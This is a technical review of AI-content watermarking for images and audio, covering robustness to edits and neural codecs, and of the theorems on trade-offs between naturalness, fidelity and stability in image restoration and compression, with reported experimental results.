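Google's SynthID-Image shows what a company asks of a watermark that it puts on billions of images. Gowal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, list the requirements as image quality, reliable detection, robustness to everyday edits, room for a message, security and speed. They state the training goal for detection as a constrained problem:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

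The embedder $f$ marks a picture $x$, a random edit $\tau$ alters it, and the detector $g$ should output $+1$ for a marked picture and $-1$ for an unmarked one. The function $\ell$ penalises wrong outputs, and the second term penalises false alarms. The perceptual distance $d$ can be at most $\epsilon$. SynthID-Image handles reading the message as a separate task.

The formula is an ideal, since nobody has a distance $d$ that matches human vision. In practice, the team controls the trade-off by combining losses, simulated edits and ways of encoding the message. It can also leave certain images unmarked, such as nearly uniform ones. Even faint patterns are visible in these, and a model that must hide its mark in them becomes less robust on all other images.

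In deployment, marking should also add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate an image, and detection has to be fast because the detector may run on a large share of the pictures people post online. A flaw in the embedder is much harder to fix after release than a flaw in the detector, because Google can improve the detector at any time but can't change the mark on pictures that users have already downloaded.

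Gowal and colleagues published results for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. It writes 136 bits into 512×512-pixel images. To assess quality, they generated 1,000 images in 25 categories, including sketches and black-and-white photographs, and collected 10,000 ratings for each watermarking model, half of them for unmarked images. They discarded ratings from raters who missed too many obvious artefacts in test images.

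SynthID-O produced the smallest increase in reported artefacts, followed by Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark and WAM. StegaStamp produced the largest. Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q scored well on computed measures but did poorly with the raters. This also matters for Pixel Seal, because the Google raters' results are independent evidence for the bad scores that Meta's private JND model gave those two.

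To test detection, the team applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs, first at random strengths and then at each edit's most severe setting. They set each model's threshold to wrongly flag an average of one in 1,000 unmarked pictures under the severe edits. The table shows the share of marked pictures that each model detected, using the midpoint where ties produced a narrow range.

| Model | Random strength | Most severe strength | Combined edits, most severe |
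|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 27.5% |
| InvisMark | 70.2% | 60.3% | 7.4% |

SynthID-O's lead is too large to be due to chance. It also persisted when the team tested each model at the image size that suits it best, which removes a possible advantage from image size. Reading the message was somewhat harder than detecting the watermark. Bit accuracy was 98% across the severe edits and 89% for severe combinations of edits.

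The ranking still depends heavily on the choice of edits. InvisMark detected its watermark in only 7% of pictures after Google's severe combinations of edits, but read at least 94% of its bits after Meta's combined edit. Google selected the 30 edits while developing its own system, and the other models had trained on different lists. Pixel Seal appeared two months after Google's paper, and Meta compared it only with publicly available models, so neither paper shows whether Pixel Seal or Google's system is better.

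Even the severe setting measures robustness to edits rather than adversarial robustness. Gowal and colleagues describe tests against attackers. They also describe losses that tie each watermark pattern to its image, so that the pattern fails if someone copies it to another image. They don't report how often attempts to remove or forge the watermark succeed.

Gowal and colleagues also withhold the perceptual distance, the loss weights, the network design and the edits used in training. The results are for SynthID-O, not the version that marks Google's own images, and only trusted testers have access to Google's verification service. Outsiders can't tell whether the strong results come from a better loss, more varied training data or a larger network. They could learn some of this from a published model, but Gowal and colleagues warn that removing a watermark is particularly easy when the attacker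 has an open model.

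## Training audio watermarks

Audio watermarks can use auditory masking to stay inaudible. A loud note at 1,000 Hz hides a faint tone at 1,050 Hz much better than it hides a faint tone at 3,000 Hz. It also hides faint sounds shortly after it and, over a much shorter time, just before it.

### Masking in time and frequency

*XAttnMark* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a training loss based on masking in both time and frequency. It divides the sound into tiles, each covering one frequency band at one moment. A tile acts as a masker if its magnitude exceeds 80% of the highest in its band. The level a masker can hide falls steadily with distance. In time, masking extends 200 milliseconds forward but only 20 backward. In frequency, its range depends on the ear's critical bandwidth, which the paper's formula puts at about 160 Hz around a 1,000 Hz tone and 690 Hz around a 4,000 Hz tone. The level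 falls more slowly towards higher frequencies, because low sounds mask high ones better than the reverse.

Let $E$ be the highest masking level, in decibels, that any masker produces at a tile. The tile is masked if $E$ is above its own level in the marked recording. The loss is

$$L_{\text{TF}} = \sum_{\text{tiles}} \frac{(S_w - S)^2}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 1 + 10^{E/20} \text{ if masked, and } 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

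where $S$ and $S_w$ are the tile's magnitudes before and after marking. If a masker at 40 dB has faded to 20 dB at a neighbouring tile, $\lambda$ is 11, and a change there costs one eleventh as much as in an exposed tile. The formula depends on the recording's scale, however. If software stores the same sound at a hundredth of the magnitude, $E$ becomes −20 dB and $\lambda$ only 1.1, so the loss hardly distinguishes masked tiles from exposed ones.

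### AudioSeal

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez et al., 2024) introduced Meta's AudioSeal, which uses a simpler masking loss. Its embedder (the "generator" in the paper) receives one second of speech, or 16,000 samples, and produces a faint waveform $\delta$ to add to the speech. The detector gives the probability that each sample is watermarked. It can also read a 16-bit message that identifies the speech model.

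These sample-by-sample outputs let the detector find a few fake words inside a genuine recording. To train this, San Roman and colleagues pick five tenth-of-a-second stretches in each marked clip. They replace each stretch with the original sound (probability 0.4), silence (0.2) or another recording (0.2), or leave it unchanged (0.2). The detector's loss compares its output with the correct label at every sample. An attack layer also edits the clip. It applies an edit more often when the detector performs badly on it, which moves training slightly from the average case towards the worst case.

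The loudness loss splits the speech $s$ and the watermark $\delta$ into frequency bands and short windows. For each band $b$ and window $w$, it compares their loudness under the broadcasting standard BS.1770:

$$l_{b,w} = \text{Loudness}(\delta_{b,w}) - \text{Loudness}(s_{b,w}), \qquad L_{\text{loud}} = \sum_{b,w} \text{softmax}(l)_{b,w}\, l_{b,w}$$

The softmax gives most of the weight to the tiles where the watermark is loudest relative to the speech. If the watermark is 20 dB below the speech in one tile and 25 dB below it in another, the weights are 99.3% and 0.7%. Training therefore mainly reduces the watermark where it is most exposed and changes it little where it is already inaudible. Liu and colleagues object that the loss compares the watermark only with the speech in the same tile, so it ignores masking by neighbouring sounds.

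AudioSeal's other quality losses measure the size of $\delta$, compare spectrograms and use discriminators. With EnCodec's gradient balancing, the loudness loss contributes 62% of the gradient from the quality losses, and the discriminators contribute 25%. Liu and colleagues cut the discriminator weight from 4 to 1 in their model because a discriminator can also penalise changes that listeners don't notice.

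San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with WavMark, an earlier neural watermark. The signal-to-noise ratio was 26.0 dB for AudioSeal and 38.3 dB for WavMark, so AudioSeal's mark had about 17 times the energy of WavMark's, relative to the speech. AudioSeal still had the better PESQ score, 4.47 against 4.30, and listeners rated it 77.1 out of 100, compared with 71.5 for WavMark and 80.5 for the unmarked speech. The margins of error were six to seven points, so the listening test doesn't establish that AudioSeal sounds better, but it suggests that a much stronger mark need not sound worse if it is well placed.

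Over 15 test conditions, AudioSeal's average detection accuracy was 96% and WavMark's was 85%. After compression with EnCodec, AudioSeal's accuracy was 98% and WavMark's was 51%, where guessing would give 50%. These results overstate how accurate both systems would be in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold separately for each edit, and a service wouldn't know which edit a file had been through.

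The loudness loss also affects which edits the watermark survives. It favours putting the watermark where speech has the most energy, mostly at low frequencies. When a filter removed everything below 1,500 Hz, AudioSeal's accuracy fell to 61%, while WavMark, which uses higher frequencies, stayed at 100%. San Roman and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because removing everything below 1,500 Hz damages speech more than removing everything above it.

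They also report that the detector locates one marked second in a ten-second clip almost exactly, with an overlap of 0.99 between the true and detected stretches, compared with 0.35 for WavMark. An appendix gives 0.80 for what appears to be the same test, still a clear lead. The system's resistance to deliberate attacks depends on keeping the detector secret. An attacker with a copy of the detector raised its error by around 80% while keeping PESQ above 4, whereas attackers without one had to damage the sound badly.

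### SilentCipher

Singh, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), in *SilentCipher*, replaced perceptual losses with hard limits. Their embedder works on the magnitudes $C$ of a spectrogram and may only reduce them:

$$C' = \max(0,\ C - w), \qquad w \ge 0, \qquad \lVert w\rVert = 10^{-\alpha/20}\,\lVert C\rVert$$

A frequency bin with a magnitude of 10 might drop to 9.9, but an empty bin stays empty, so the watermark can't add hiss to a silent band. The user sets $\alpha$, the minimum signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), in decibels. At 47 dB, the norm of the total change is about 0.4% of the original's norm. Because the scaling fixes the amount of distortion, a squared-error loss would give the network nothing to learn from, so training uses only the message loss.

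The rule is inspired by masking but doesn't compute a full masking threshold. Each bin can change by at most its own level, so the network could delete a bin completely if the overall distortion limit allowed it.

Singh and colleagues had twelve audio engineers compare watermarked clips with the originals. They chose clips with most of their energy in the lower frequencies, because every system they tested was inaudible on fuller sounds. The engineers never heard a difference with SilentCipher or with AudioWmark, a traditional method, but always heard one with WavMark. AudioWmark was inaudible even though it distorted the audio more than WavMark did, with an SDR of 33 dB compared with 38 dB.

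A separate test gives stronger evidence for the rule that the network may only remove energy. When Singh and colleagues let it add energy as well, keeping the SDR at 47 dB, the share of comparisons in which the engineers heard no difference fell from 100% to zero. Singh and colleagues also trained SilentCipher through real MP3, Ogg and AAC compression, using a straight-through estimator. Without this step, message accuracy after MP3 compression fell from 100% to zero.

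### Neural codecs as an unintended threat

A voice-message app that uses a neural codec could erase a watermark even if neither the sender nor the app's developer wants it to. Codecs and watermarks conflicted before neural networks. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) points out that watermarks often hide information using models of hearing similar to those that codecs use to discard it.

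In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested five watermarks on 200 clips of clean speech from 20 people. They set each detection threshold to flag 1% of unmarked clips. Four of the five systems, including AudioSeal and WavMark, detected every marked clip after MP3 or Opus compression, but those four detected at most 7% after any of four low-bitrate speech codecs. The fifth, Collaborative Watermark, detected 37% to 44% after three of the speech codecs and 2% after the fourth. One of the speech codecs, FACodec, scored higher than MP3 on an automatic quality measure, so it may remove a mark with little loss of audio quality.

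*A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested four watermarks against 20 kinds of processing, using speech, music and environmental sounds from nine collections. AudioSeal's extractor read 96% of message bits correctly after EnCodec but only 52% after DAC, another neural codec. O'Reilly and colleagues had found that AudioSeal's mark always remained detectable after DAC, but detecting a mark is easier than reading its message. Turning the waveform upside down, which people normally can't hear, left only 18% of AudioSeal's bits correct, so far below chance that it suggests the extractor read most bits as their opposites.

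Özer and colleagues then retrained AudioSeal and SilentCipher with all 20 kinds of processing in the attack layer, including both codecs. SilentCipher's bit accuracy rose from 33% to 67% after EnCodec and from 32% to 42% after DAC. AudioSeal's rose by eight percentage points after DAC, but neither system recovered a complete message after that codec. AudioSeal's automatic quality scores did not get worse. SilentCipher's signal-to-noise ratio fell from 49 to 32 dB, mainly because the researchers deliberately allowed a stronger mark, and its predicted listener rating fell from 4.98 to 4.88. The retraining also used different recordings, so the codecs may not account for all of these changes.

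*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) isolates the choice of training codec much better. Juvela trained seven copies of one watermarking model that differed only in the codec between the embedder and detector. The embedder is a modified DAC codec that reconstructs the speech with a mark in it, and the detector only decides whether a mark is present. The table shows four of the trained versions beside AudioSeal, with the share of 1,000 marked clips each detected at a 1% false-alarm rate on unmarked clips.

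| Processing before detection | No codec in training | EnCodec | Mimi | Mimi and SNAC | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 41% | 9% | 57% | 87% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 1% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 63% |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 1% | 7% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 1% | 2% | 28% | 63% | 2% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbps | 1% | 1% | 97% | 84% | 1% |
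| SNAC, 0.98 kbps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 80% | 1% |
| NanoCodec, 1.89 kbps | 2% | 2% | 74% | 77% | 1% |

Training through EnCodec made the model robust to little except EnCodec. It even missed 79% of unprocessed marked clips, probably because every training clip had passed through the codec. Mixing in unprocessed clips, as *MBRS* does for images, might have prevented this. Mimi and SNAC compress speech much further while keeping it natural, and Juvela suggests that they force the mark into a more essential part of the signal. Training with both worked best overall, though AudioSeal was still better under MP3. The new model also failed most of the time after reverberation or several codecs in a row.

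The extra robustness did not clearly make the watermark more audible. Twenty-six listeners compared marked speech with the originals on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.23 for the version trained without a codec and −0.09 for the one trained with Mimi and SNAC, both within the margin of error of zero. The margins were about 0.3, however, so the test could have missed a small loss in quality. PESQ fell from 4.43 to 4.39.

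Other recent systems put the mark in a codec's compressed representation of the sound. DeltaMark, from *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), was trained with EnCodec. It detected 96.5% of marks after the audio passed through the DAC codec, at a setting where AudioSeal detected 55%, but only 7% after TiCodec. *NeuMark* (2026) also reports better survival than AudioSeal under neural codecs, but severe losses under WavTokenizer, which compresses very strongly. Training with codecs improves robustness, but none of these systems withstands every codec.

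### Would a perfect codec erase every inaudible watermark?

Özer and colleagues suspect that neural codecs will eventually win, because codecs remove the same inaudible information that watermarks add. Their argument has two premises. A perfect perceptual codec $K$ gives the same output for any two signals that sound the same, and the original $x$ and the marked version $x_w$ sound the same. It follows that

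$$K(x_w) = K(x)$$

No detector can then do better than guessing, however it was trained, because the two files are identical.

The logic is sound, but no useful codec can satisfy the first premise exactly. Suppose listeners can't hear a change in level of less than 1 dB. The codec must give one output for tones at 60 and 60.5 dB, the same output for 60.5 and 61 dB, and so on, until tones at every level come out identical. A working codec must therefore give different outputs for some levels that listeners can't tell apart. If it rounds to whole decibels, 60.4 becomes 60 and 60.6 becomes 61, so a watermark can survive by making an inaudible change of 0.2 dB across the rounding threshold. Only watermarks that fit the codec's thresholds survive this way, and another codec may have different thresholds. This may be why Juvela's EnCodec-trained model failed under nearly every other codec.

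Existing codecs also keep a lot of inaudible detail at high bitrates. In tests of *CochlearMark* (2026), a watermark based on a model of the auditory nerve, 87% of marks survived EnCodec at 24 kbps but only 20% at 6 kbps. AudioSeal's detection rate in Juvela's tests fell from 99% at 12 kbps to 63% at 6 kbps. Better codecs will probably keep less inaudible detail, so marks that depend on it may stop working.

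At very low bit rates, codecs may also alter audible features. *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (2026) reports PESQ scores between 1.63 and 1.75 for three such codecs, out of a maximum of 4.64, yet describes the speech as natural and fully intelligible. If a codec keeps the words and the speaker's voice but changes how the recording sounds, the loss of a watermark doesn't show that the codec removed only inaudible features.

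The second premise fails if listeners can hear the mark but don't mind it. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020) argued similarly that an image watermark must subtly affect what people perceive to survive compression. Juvela's models may already add marks that listeners can hear. The version trained with Mimi survived that codec 97% of the time at only 1.1 kbps, and listeners rated only which recording sounded better, so the test did not measure whether they could tell the two apart.

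A speech generator could also embed a watermark in the timing of its speech. Suppose a synthetic newsreader pauses for either 0.3 or 0.4 seconds after a comma, and a secret key determines which. Listeners can hear the pause, so a perfect codec has to preserve it. They have no reason to object to it because they never hear the alternative. O'Reilly and colleagues note that watermarks added to finished speech can't change pitch, pronunciation or timing in this way. A singer would not want a watermark to change the timing of a recorded performance, so the freedom to make such changes is mostly limited to synthetic sound.

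Real codecs can still damage such watermarks. *MARC* (2026) embeds its message while a model generates speech as a sequence of tokens, which are codes for short pieces of sound. It tests the watermark directly against codecs because re-encoding the speech can replace some tokens and shift others.

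## Sharpness and stability in restoration and compression models

A codec that makes speech sound natural at a very low bit rate has to generate detail to replace some of what its encoder discarded. Restoration models also generate missing detail when they sharpen a blurred face. This detail can differ from the original, and a slight change in the input can change it completely. Mathematicians have proved results about both problems.

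### Fidelity and naturalness

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that once damage has destroyed information, a restoration model generally can't have the best possible fidelity and the best possible naturalness at once. They call poor fidelity "distortion" and use "perceptual quality" for naturalness alone. Let $X$ be the original picture, $Y$ the damaged one and $\hat{X}$ the model's output. Their measure of naturalness is how often an ideal observer, who sees one picture at a time, could tell real pictures from outputs:

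$$P_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 when real pictures and outputs have the same distribution, so the observer can only guess, and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap.

Their simplest example is a picture with a single pixel, whose value is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The picture is damaged by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model with the lowest squared error outputs the average of the three values, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy input. For an input of 0.3, that average is 0.21. No real picture has this value, so the ideal observer can always tell that the output is not real. In real photographs, averaging many sharp possibilities produces a blur. A model that outputs the most probable value avoids such averages, but it never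 outputs 0, which is the value of a fifth of the originals. The ideal observer can therefore tell its outputs from real pictures 60% of the time.

The proof covers any measure of distortion, so replacing squared error with SSIM or LPIPS doesn't remove the conflict. The conflict can disappear in special cases. For example, if the original is never 0, picking the most probable value gives −1 and 1 equally often, exactly as in the originals. But Blau and Michaeli show that no measure with a unique best model can guarantee such a match once the problem changes slightly, for instance when the noise gets stronger.

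The loss of fidelity can be small. *Flow Map Denoisers* states a formula for it, which holds when squared error measures fidelity and the Wasserstein-2 distance measures naturalness. That distance is roughly how far one would have to move the outputs to turn them into a set of real pictures. In the notation of *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), the lowest possible squared error at a distance of $P$ is

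$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\ 0\}\big)^2$$

where $D^*$ is the lowest error any model can reach and $P^*$ is that model's distance from real pictures. Suppose the original and the noise both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Halving the noisy value gives the lowest error, 0.5, but the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1, so $P^*$ is 0.29. Perfect naturalness raises the error to 0.586, which costs 0.7 dB of PSNR. The model that achieves this divides the noisy value by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2.

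Perfectly natural outputs never require more than 3 dB of extra squared error. A model can produce them by drawing at random from the originals that might have produced the input, which makes its average squared error exactly twice the minimum. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that the best compromises between fidelity and naturalness are simple mixtures of the most faithful model's output and the output of the most faithful perfectly natural model. Developers can therefore choose a compromise after training.

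### The perception-robustness theorem

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved a second result, about models that always give the same output for the same input. If such a model's outputs look natural and also fit the inputs, the model must react strongly to some small changes in the input. Its Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, satisfies

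$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of pairs. One set pairs each damaged picture with its original, and the other pairs each damaged picture with the model's output. The positive constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ depend on the restoration problem but not on the model. If a better model cuts $W$ to a quarter, the first term doubles. As $W$ approaches zero, $K$ grows without limit.

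To see why, consider an extreme case in which $X$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and $Y$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, independent of $X$. A model could output −1 for every input below 0.5 and 1 for the rest. Half of its outputs are 1, as in the real data, so they look natural on their own. But the model always pairs an input of 0.3 with −1, whereas real pairs do so only half the time, so an observer who sees both inputs and outputs will notice the difference.

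Switching more often can hide this, for example if the model outputs −1 for inputs below 0.01, 1 for inputs from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. $W$ falls from 0.25 to 0.005, half the width of an interval, but adding 0.01 to almost any input now flips the output. Halving the interval width would halve both $W$ and the change needed to flip the output. A continuous model has to pass through the values between −1 and 1 at each switch, and has to do so quickly because those values look fake. If each switch takes a tenth of an interval, the output changes 2,000 times as fast as the input.

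The general proof uses the same idea. When the damage destroys information, some inputs have at least two plausible originals that differ by some distance $\beta$. If $W$ is small, most of the model's pairs lie within a multiple of $\sqrt{W}$ of real pairs. So near such an ambiguous input, there must be one input whose output resembles the first original and another whose output resembles the second. These two inputs differ by at most $c\sqrt{W}$, for some constant $c$, while their outputs differ by nearly $\beta$. Dividing the output difference by the input difference gives the bound.

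### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that the damage destroyed information, so that several originals could have produced the same input. This is true of most denoising, deblurring and enlargement, but not of halving a picture's brightness without rounding, because doubling the values restores the picture perfectly with a Lipschitz constant of only 2.

The model must also be deterministic. Ohayon and colleagues argue that users often want this. For example, a radiologist who processes the same scan twice doesn't want two different images. Networks trained with a discriminator loss also tend to ignore any random input, so many developers leave it out.

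The last assumption is that outputs are both natural and consistent. An output is consistent if the same kind of damage could turn it back into the input. Neither property alone is enough for the theorem. A model that always outputs the same grey square is perfectly stable but not natural. The denoiser that divides by $\sqrt{2}$ is perfectly natural, reasonably faithful and very stable, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.71.

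That denoiser isn't fully consistent, though. It always removes 29% of the input as noise, so it removes more from large values than from small ones. Real noise doesn't depend on the original in this way, and is more than twice as strong as what the denoiser removes. For rare inputs beyond about 3.4 in either direction, the denoiser even has a larger average error than a model that picks a plausible original at random. The inconsistency would matter to a scientist who studies the noise, but might not matter to someone cleaning up a holiday photograph. The theorem therefore allows stable models whose output looks good, provided the user can accept some inconsistency. It is less clear whether such models exist for real photographs, because the example relies on a very simple distribution.

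### Tests on denoising, enlargement and faces

Ohayon and colleagues first trained small neural denoisers on this problem with two normal distributions. Their loss was

$$L = L_{\text{discriminator}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f(Y) - f(Y+Z))^2\big]$$

where $f$ is the denoiser and $Z$ is a small random change. The discriminator saw the noisy input next to the original or the output, so it could penalise inconsistent outputs as well as unnatural ones. The second term is a stability loss. With $\lambda = 0$, the denoiser's output zigzagged up and down as the input rose. Larger values of $\lambda$ smoothed out the zigzag but made the pairs less realistic. Since the denoisers differed only in $\lambda$, this is clean evidence of the trade-off, though for pictures of one pixel.

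They then tested 14 published models that enlarge pictures to four times their width and height. They took 100 test pictures from DIV2K, a standard collection, and degraded them in three ways. An attack changed each input pixel by at most 1 grey level, which nobody would notice. The researchers divided the change in the output by the change in the input and averaged the result over all pictures. This average can't exceed the Lipschitz constant and is less likely to reflect a single odd picture.

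Nobody can compute $W$ for photographs, so the experiments used a version of FID instead. FID compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, using features from an image-recognition network, and a lower score means the sets are more similar. This version compared input-output pairs with input-original pairs. Models with more realistic pairs tended to react more strongly to the attack under all three kinds of degradation.

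The main graphs omit models far from the trade-off, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is, although an appendix shows them all. The omitted models don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum for instability, so a bad model can be both unnatural and unstable. The models also differ in much more than naturalness, including their architecture and training data. The same pattern appeared with other measures of realism. One of these measured naturalness almost entirely, so that result provides little evidence about consistency.

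The face test shows how an attacker might exploit the instability. Ohayon and colleagues shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise and restored them with GFPGAN, a model known for realistic faces. They then altered the small pictures to make a classifier more likely to label the restored face "female". They checked the results with a second classifier, in case the attack had fooled only the first.

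| Pictures | Classified "female", GFPGAN | Classified "female", model trained on pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Restored from the unaltered input | 63.3% | 59.1% |
| Restored from the attacked input | 72.2% | 56.9% |

The same classifier labelled 61.2% of the original photographs "female". The net rise of 89 faces is about a quarter of those GFPGAN had restored as "male" before the attack. After the attack, some of GFPGAN's faces had make-up or jewellery that was absent before. The attack used a setting of 16 grey levels, far above the single level in the enlargement test, but the changes were still hard to see in the small, noisy pictures.

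The model trained on pixel error had the same training data and simulated damage as GFPGAN, and the attack did not move its results in the intended direction. In a similar test that tried to make faces look older, GFPGAN was again more vulnerable. But the two models have different architectures, and GFPGAN relies on a network already trained to generate faces, so the comparison can't show that naturalness alone caused the difference. A cleaner test would train one architecture twice, with and without the discriminator loss.

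### When instability matters

A restored face that changes after an attack may still be a plausible restoration. If the blurred input doesn't show whether the person wore earrings, a restoration with earrings is as correct as one without. Ohayon and colleagues searched for small changes to the input that alter GFPGAN's output as much as possible, and obtained several different faces that all fit the same blurred input. A user could run such a search to find out which details the model had invented.

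A plausible restoration can still mislead people who act on it. If the police restore a face from security footage, whoever controls the footage could choose which of the plausible faces they see, and the police would have no warning that others were possible. Attacks are less of a concern for someone restoring an old family photograph.

A model can also have an enormous Lipschitz constant and be safe almost everywhere. The model that switches once, at 0.5, has an infinite constant because its output jumps there, but small changes to an input of 0.3 cannot cause that jump. Any codec that rounds, including ordinary JPEG, jumps in the same way, usually by too little to see. A more useful measure is the largest amplification for changes up to a certain size, at inputs people are likely to use.

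The proof also gives some reason to expect widespread instability. As $W$ approaches zero, the share of ambiguous inputs that have two very different outputs nearby approaches 100%. A nearly perfect model would therefore be unstable around almost every picture with several plausible originals. But the constants are unknown for photographs, so nobody can calculate whether today's models are close enough to perfect for this to apply. The attacks on the enlargement models are better evidence because they measured amplification on ordinary pictures.

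### Models that sample at random

The theorem's conclusion need not hold for a random model. In the example with −1 and 1, the model could ignore the input and toss a coin. Its pairs would match the real ones exactly, and for a fixed toss, changing the input would not affect the output. For the problem with two normal distributions, a perfect random denoiser halves the input and adds fresh noise, so with the noise held fixed, any change to the input changes the output by half as much.

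Making such a model repeatable can bring back the instability. A hospital might generate the random numbers from the scan file, so that the same scan always gives the same picture. Changing one pixel would then change the random numbers and possibly the whole picture. If the hospital instead used the same random numbers for every scan, the model could stay stable, but its outputs as a group might no longer look natural, just as every output would be 1 in the coin example.

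Random models aren't automatically stable either. Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, studied models that restore faces by flow matching. In flow matching, a network moves a starting picture step by step towards a clean one, and predicts the direction and speed of each step. In one of their designs, the starting picture is the damaged photograph with noise added. If a change in the picture never changes the predicted movement by more than $\rho$ times as much, then

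$$\lVert \hat{x}_2 - \hat{x}_1\rVert \le e^{\rho}\,\lVert y_2 - y_1\rVert$$

for two damaged photographs $y_1$ and $y_2$ restored with the same noise. With $\rho = 3$, the outputs can differ by up to 20 times as much as the inputs. This is an upper limit on instability, whereas the theorem sets a lower one for deterministic models, so the two don't conflict.

In the other design, the starting picture is pure noise and the network receives the damaged photograph at every step, so a change to the photograph affects the calculation each time. If $\rho_c$ limits how strongly the predicted movement reacts to the photograph, the factor becomes $\frac{\rho_c}{\rho}(e^{\rho}-1)$. Developers of this design therefore have to control two sensitivities, $\rho_c$ and $\rho$.

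Hotegni and colleagues limited sensitivity through the network's architecture and a training penalty. To apply the penalty, the software searches for the small changes that most alter the predicted movement, and penalises the resulting change in prediction only when it exceeds a threshold. Both designs became more stable under attack, especially the one that starts from the damaged photograph, and restoration quality stayed competitive with the other models tested. The researchers avoided setting a very low limit on the whole network's sensitivity because it might stop the network from recovering detail in badly damaged faces.

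Despite that concern, random models don't necessarily face the same trade-off as deterministic ones, since the random denoiser above is both perfect and stable. A good random model needs to react when the evidence changes, but only in proportion. If a small change to the input raises the chance that the person wore glasses from 50% to 51%, about one output in a hundred has to change.

### Neural image codecs under attack

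Compression adds the bit rate to the trade-off, so a developer can get a more natural picture by accepting either a larger file or lower fidelity. Blau and Michaeli extended their theory to this case in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019). However, *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) points out that the limit on the bit rate prevents some of the exact results for restoration from carrying over.

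The perception-robustness theorem is harder to apply to codecs. An attacker alters the picture before encoding, when no information has been lost, and a codec that returned every picture unchanged would be natural, consistent and stable. The theorem could apply to the decoder, which rebuilds a picture from incomplete information. But the encoder rounds its numbers, so the decoder can't switch between outputs over ever smaller changes in its input. It might still decode neighbouring codes into quite different textures. A small change to the picture could then push a few numbers over a rounding threshold and replace one texture with another.

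Bychkov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how codecs behave. Their benchmark covers ten kinds of neural codec in 47 variants, with eight attacks and nine defences. The attacks pursue several goals, such as making the decoded picture as different as possible from the attacked input, or making the file as large as possible. Two scores measure the damage to the picture:

$$\Delta = \text{VMAF}(x, x') - \text{VMAF}(C(x), C(x')), \qquad \delta = \text{VMAF}(x, C(x)) - \text{VMAF}(x', C(x'))$$

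$x$ is the clean picture, $x'$ the attacked one and $C$ the codec. A positive $\Delta$ means the codec amplified the attacker's change. A high $\delta$ means the codec reproduces the attacked picture much less faithfully than the clean one. The table gives averages over all variants and all attacks that try to spoil the decoded picture.

| Codec | Amplification $\Delta$ (lower is better) | Loss of fidelity $\delta$ (lower) |
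|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Ballé et al., hyperprior version | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Cheng et al., attention version | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| JPEG AI, high operation point | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| ELIC | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Cheng et al., anchor version | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| QRes-VAE | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CDC | 40.1 | 23.9 |

Bychkov and colleagues class the last three codecs as generative. HiFiC trains with a discriminator, and CDC rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that generative codecs are unstable because they depend on a summary of the whole picture, so a small change can affect everything at once. At first sight, the results would also fit the idea that naturalness makes codecs unstable.

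Model size is another possible explanation. Across the variants, the number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average success of the attacks, and HiFiC is the largest codec in the benchmark. To separate the effect of size from that of being generative, Bychkov and colleagues compare QRes-VAE with ELIC, which is about as large but is not generative and is more robust. The comparison is weak because QRes-VAE's poor average comes mainly from one of its three variants, which has a $\delta$ of 26.6, while the other two score 1.7 and 1.2. It is also debatable whether QRes-VAE should be grouped with the generative codecs. It is labelled generative because its architecture is a variational autoencoder, but the codecs by Ballé and colleagues use a similar framework and are among the most robust.

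The two versions of the codec by Cheng and colleagues are even clearer evidence of other causes. Neither is generative, yet one variant of the anchor version has a $\delta$ of 26.2, almost as bad as the worst variant of CDC. The corresponding variant of the attention version has a $\delta$ of only 2.8. Design or training details unrelated to naturalness must therefore be able to make a codec fragile.

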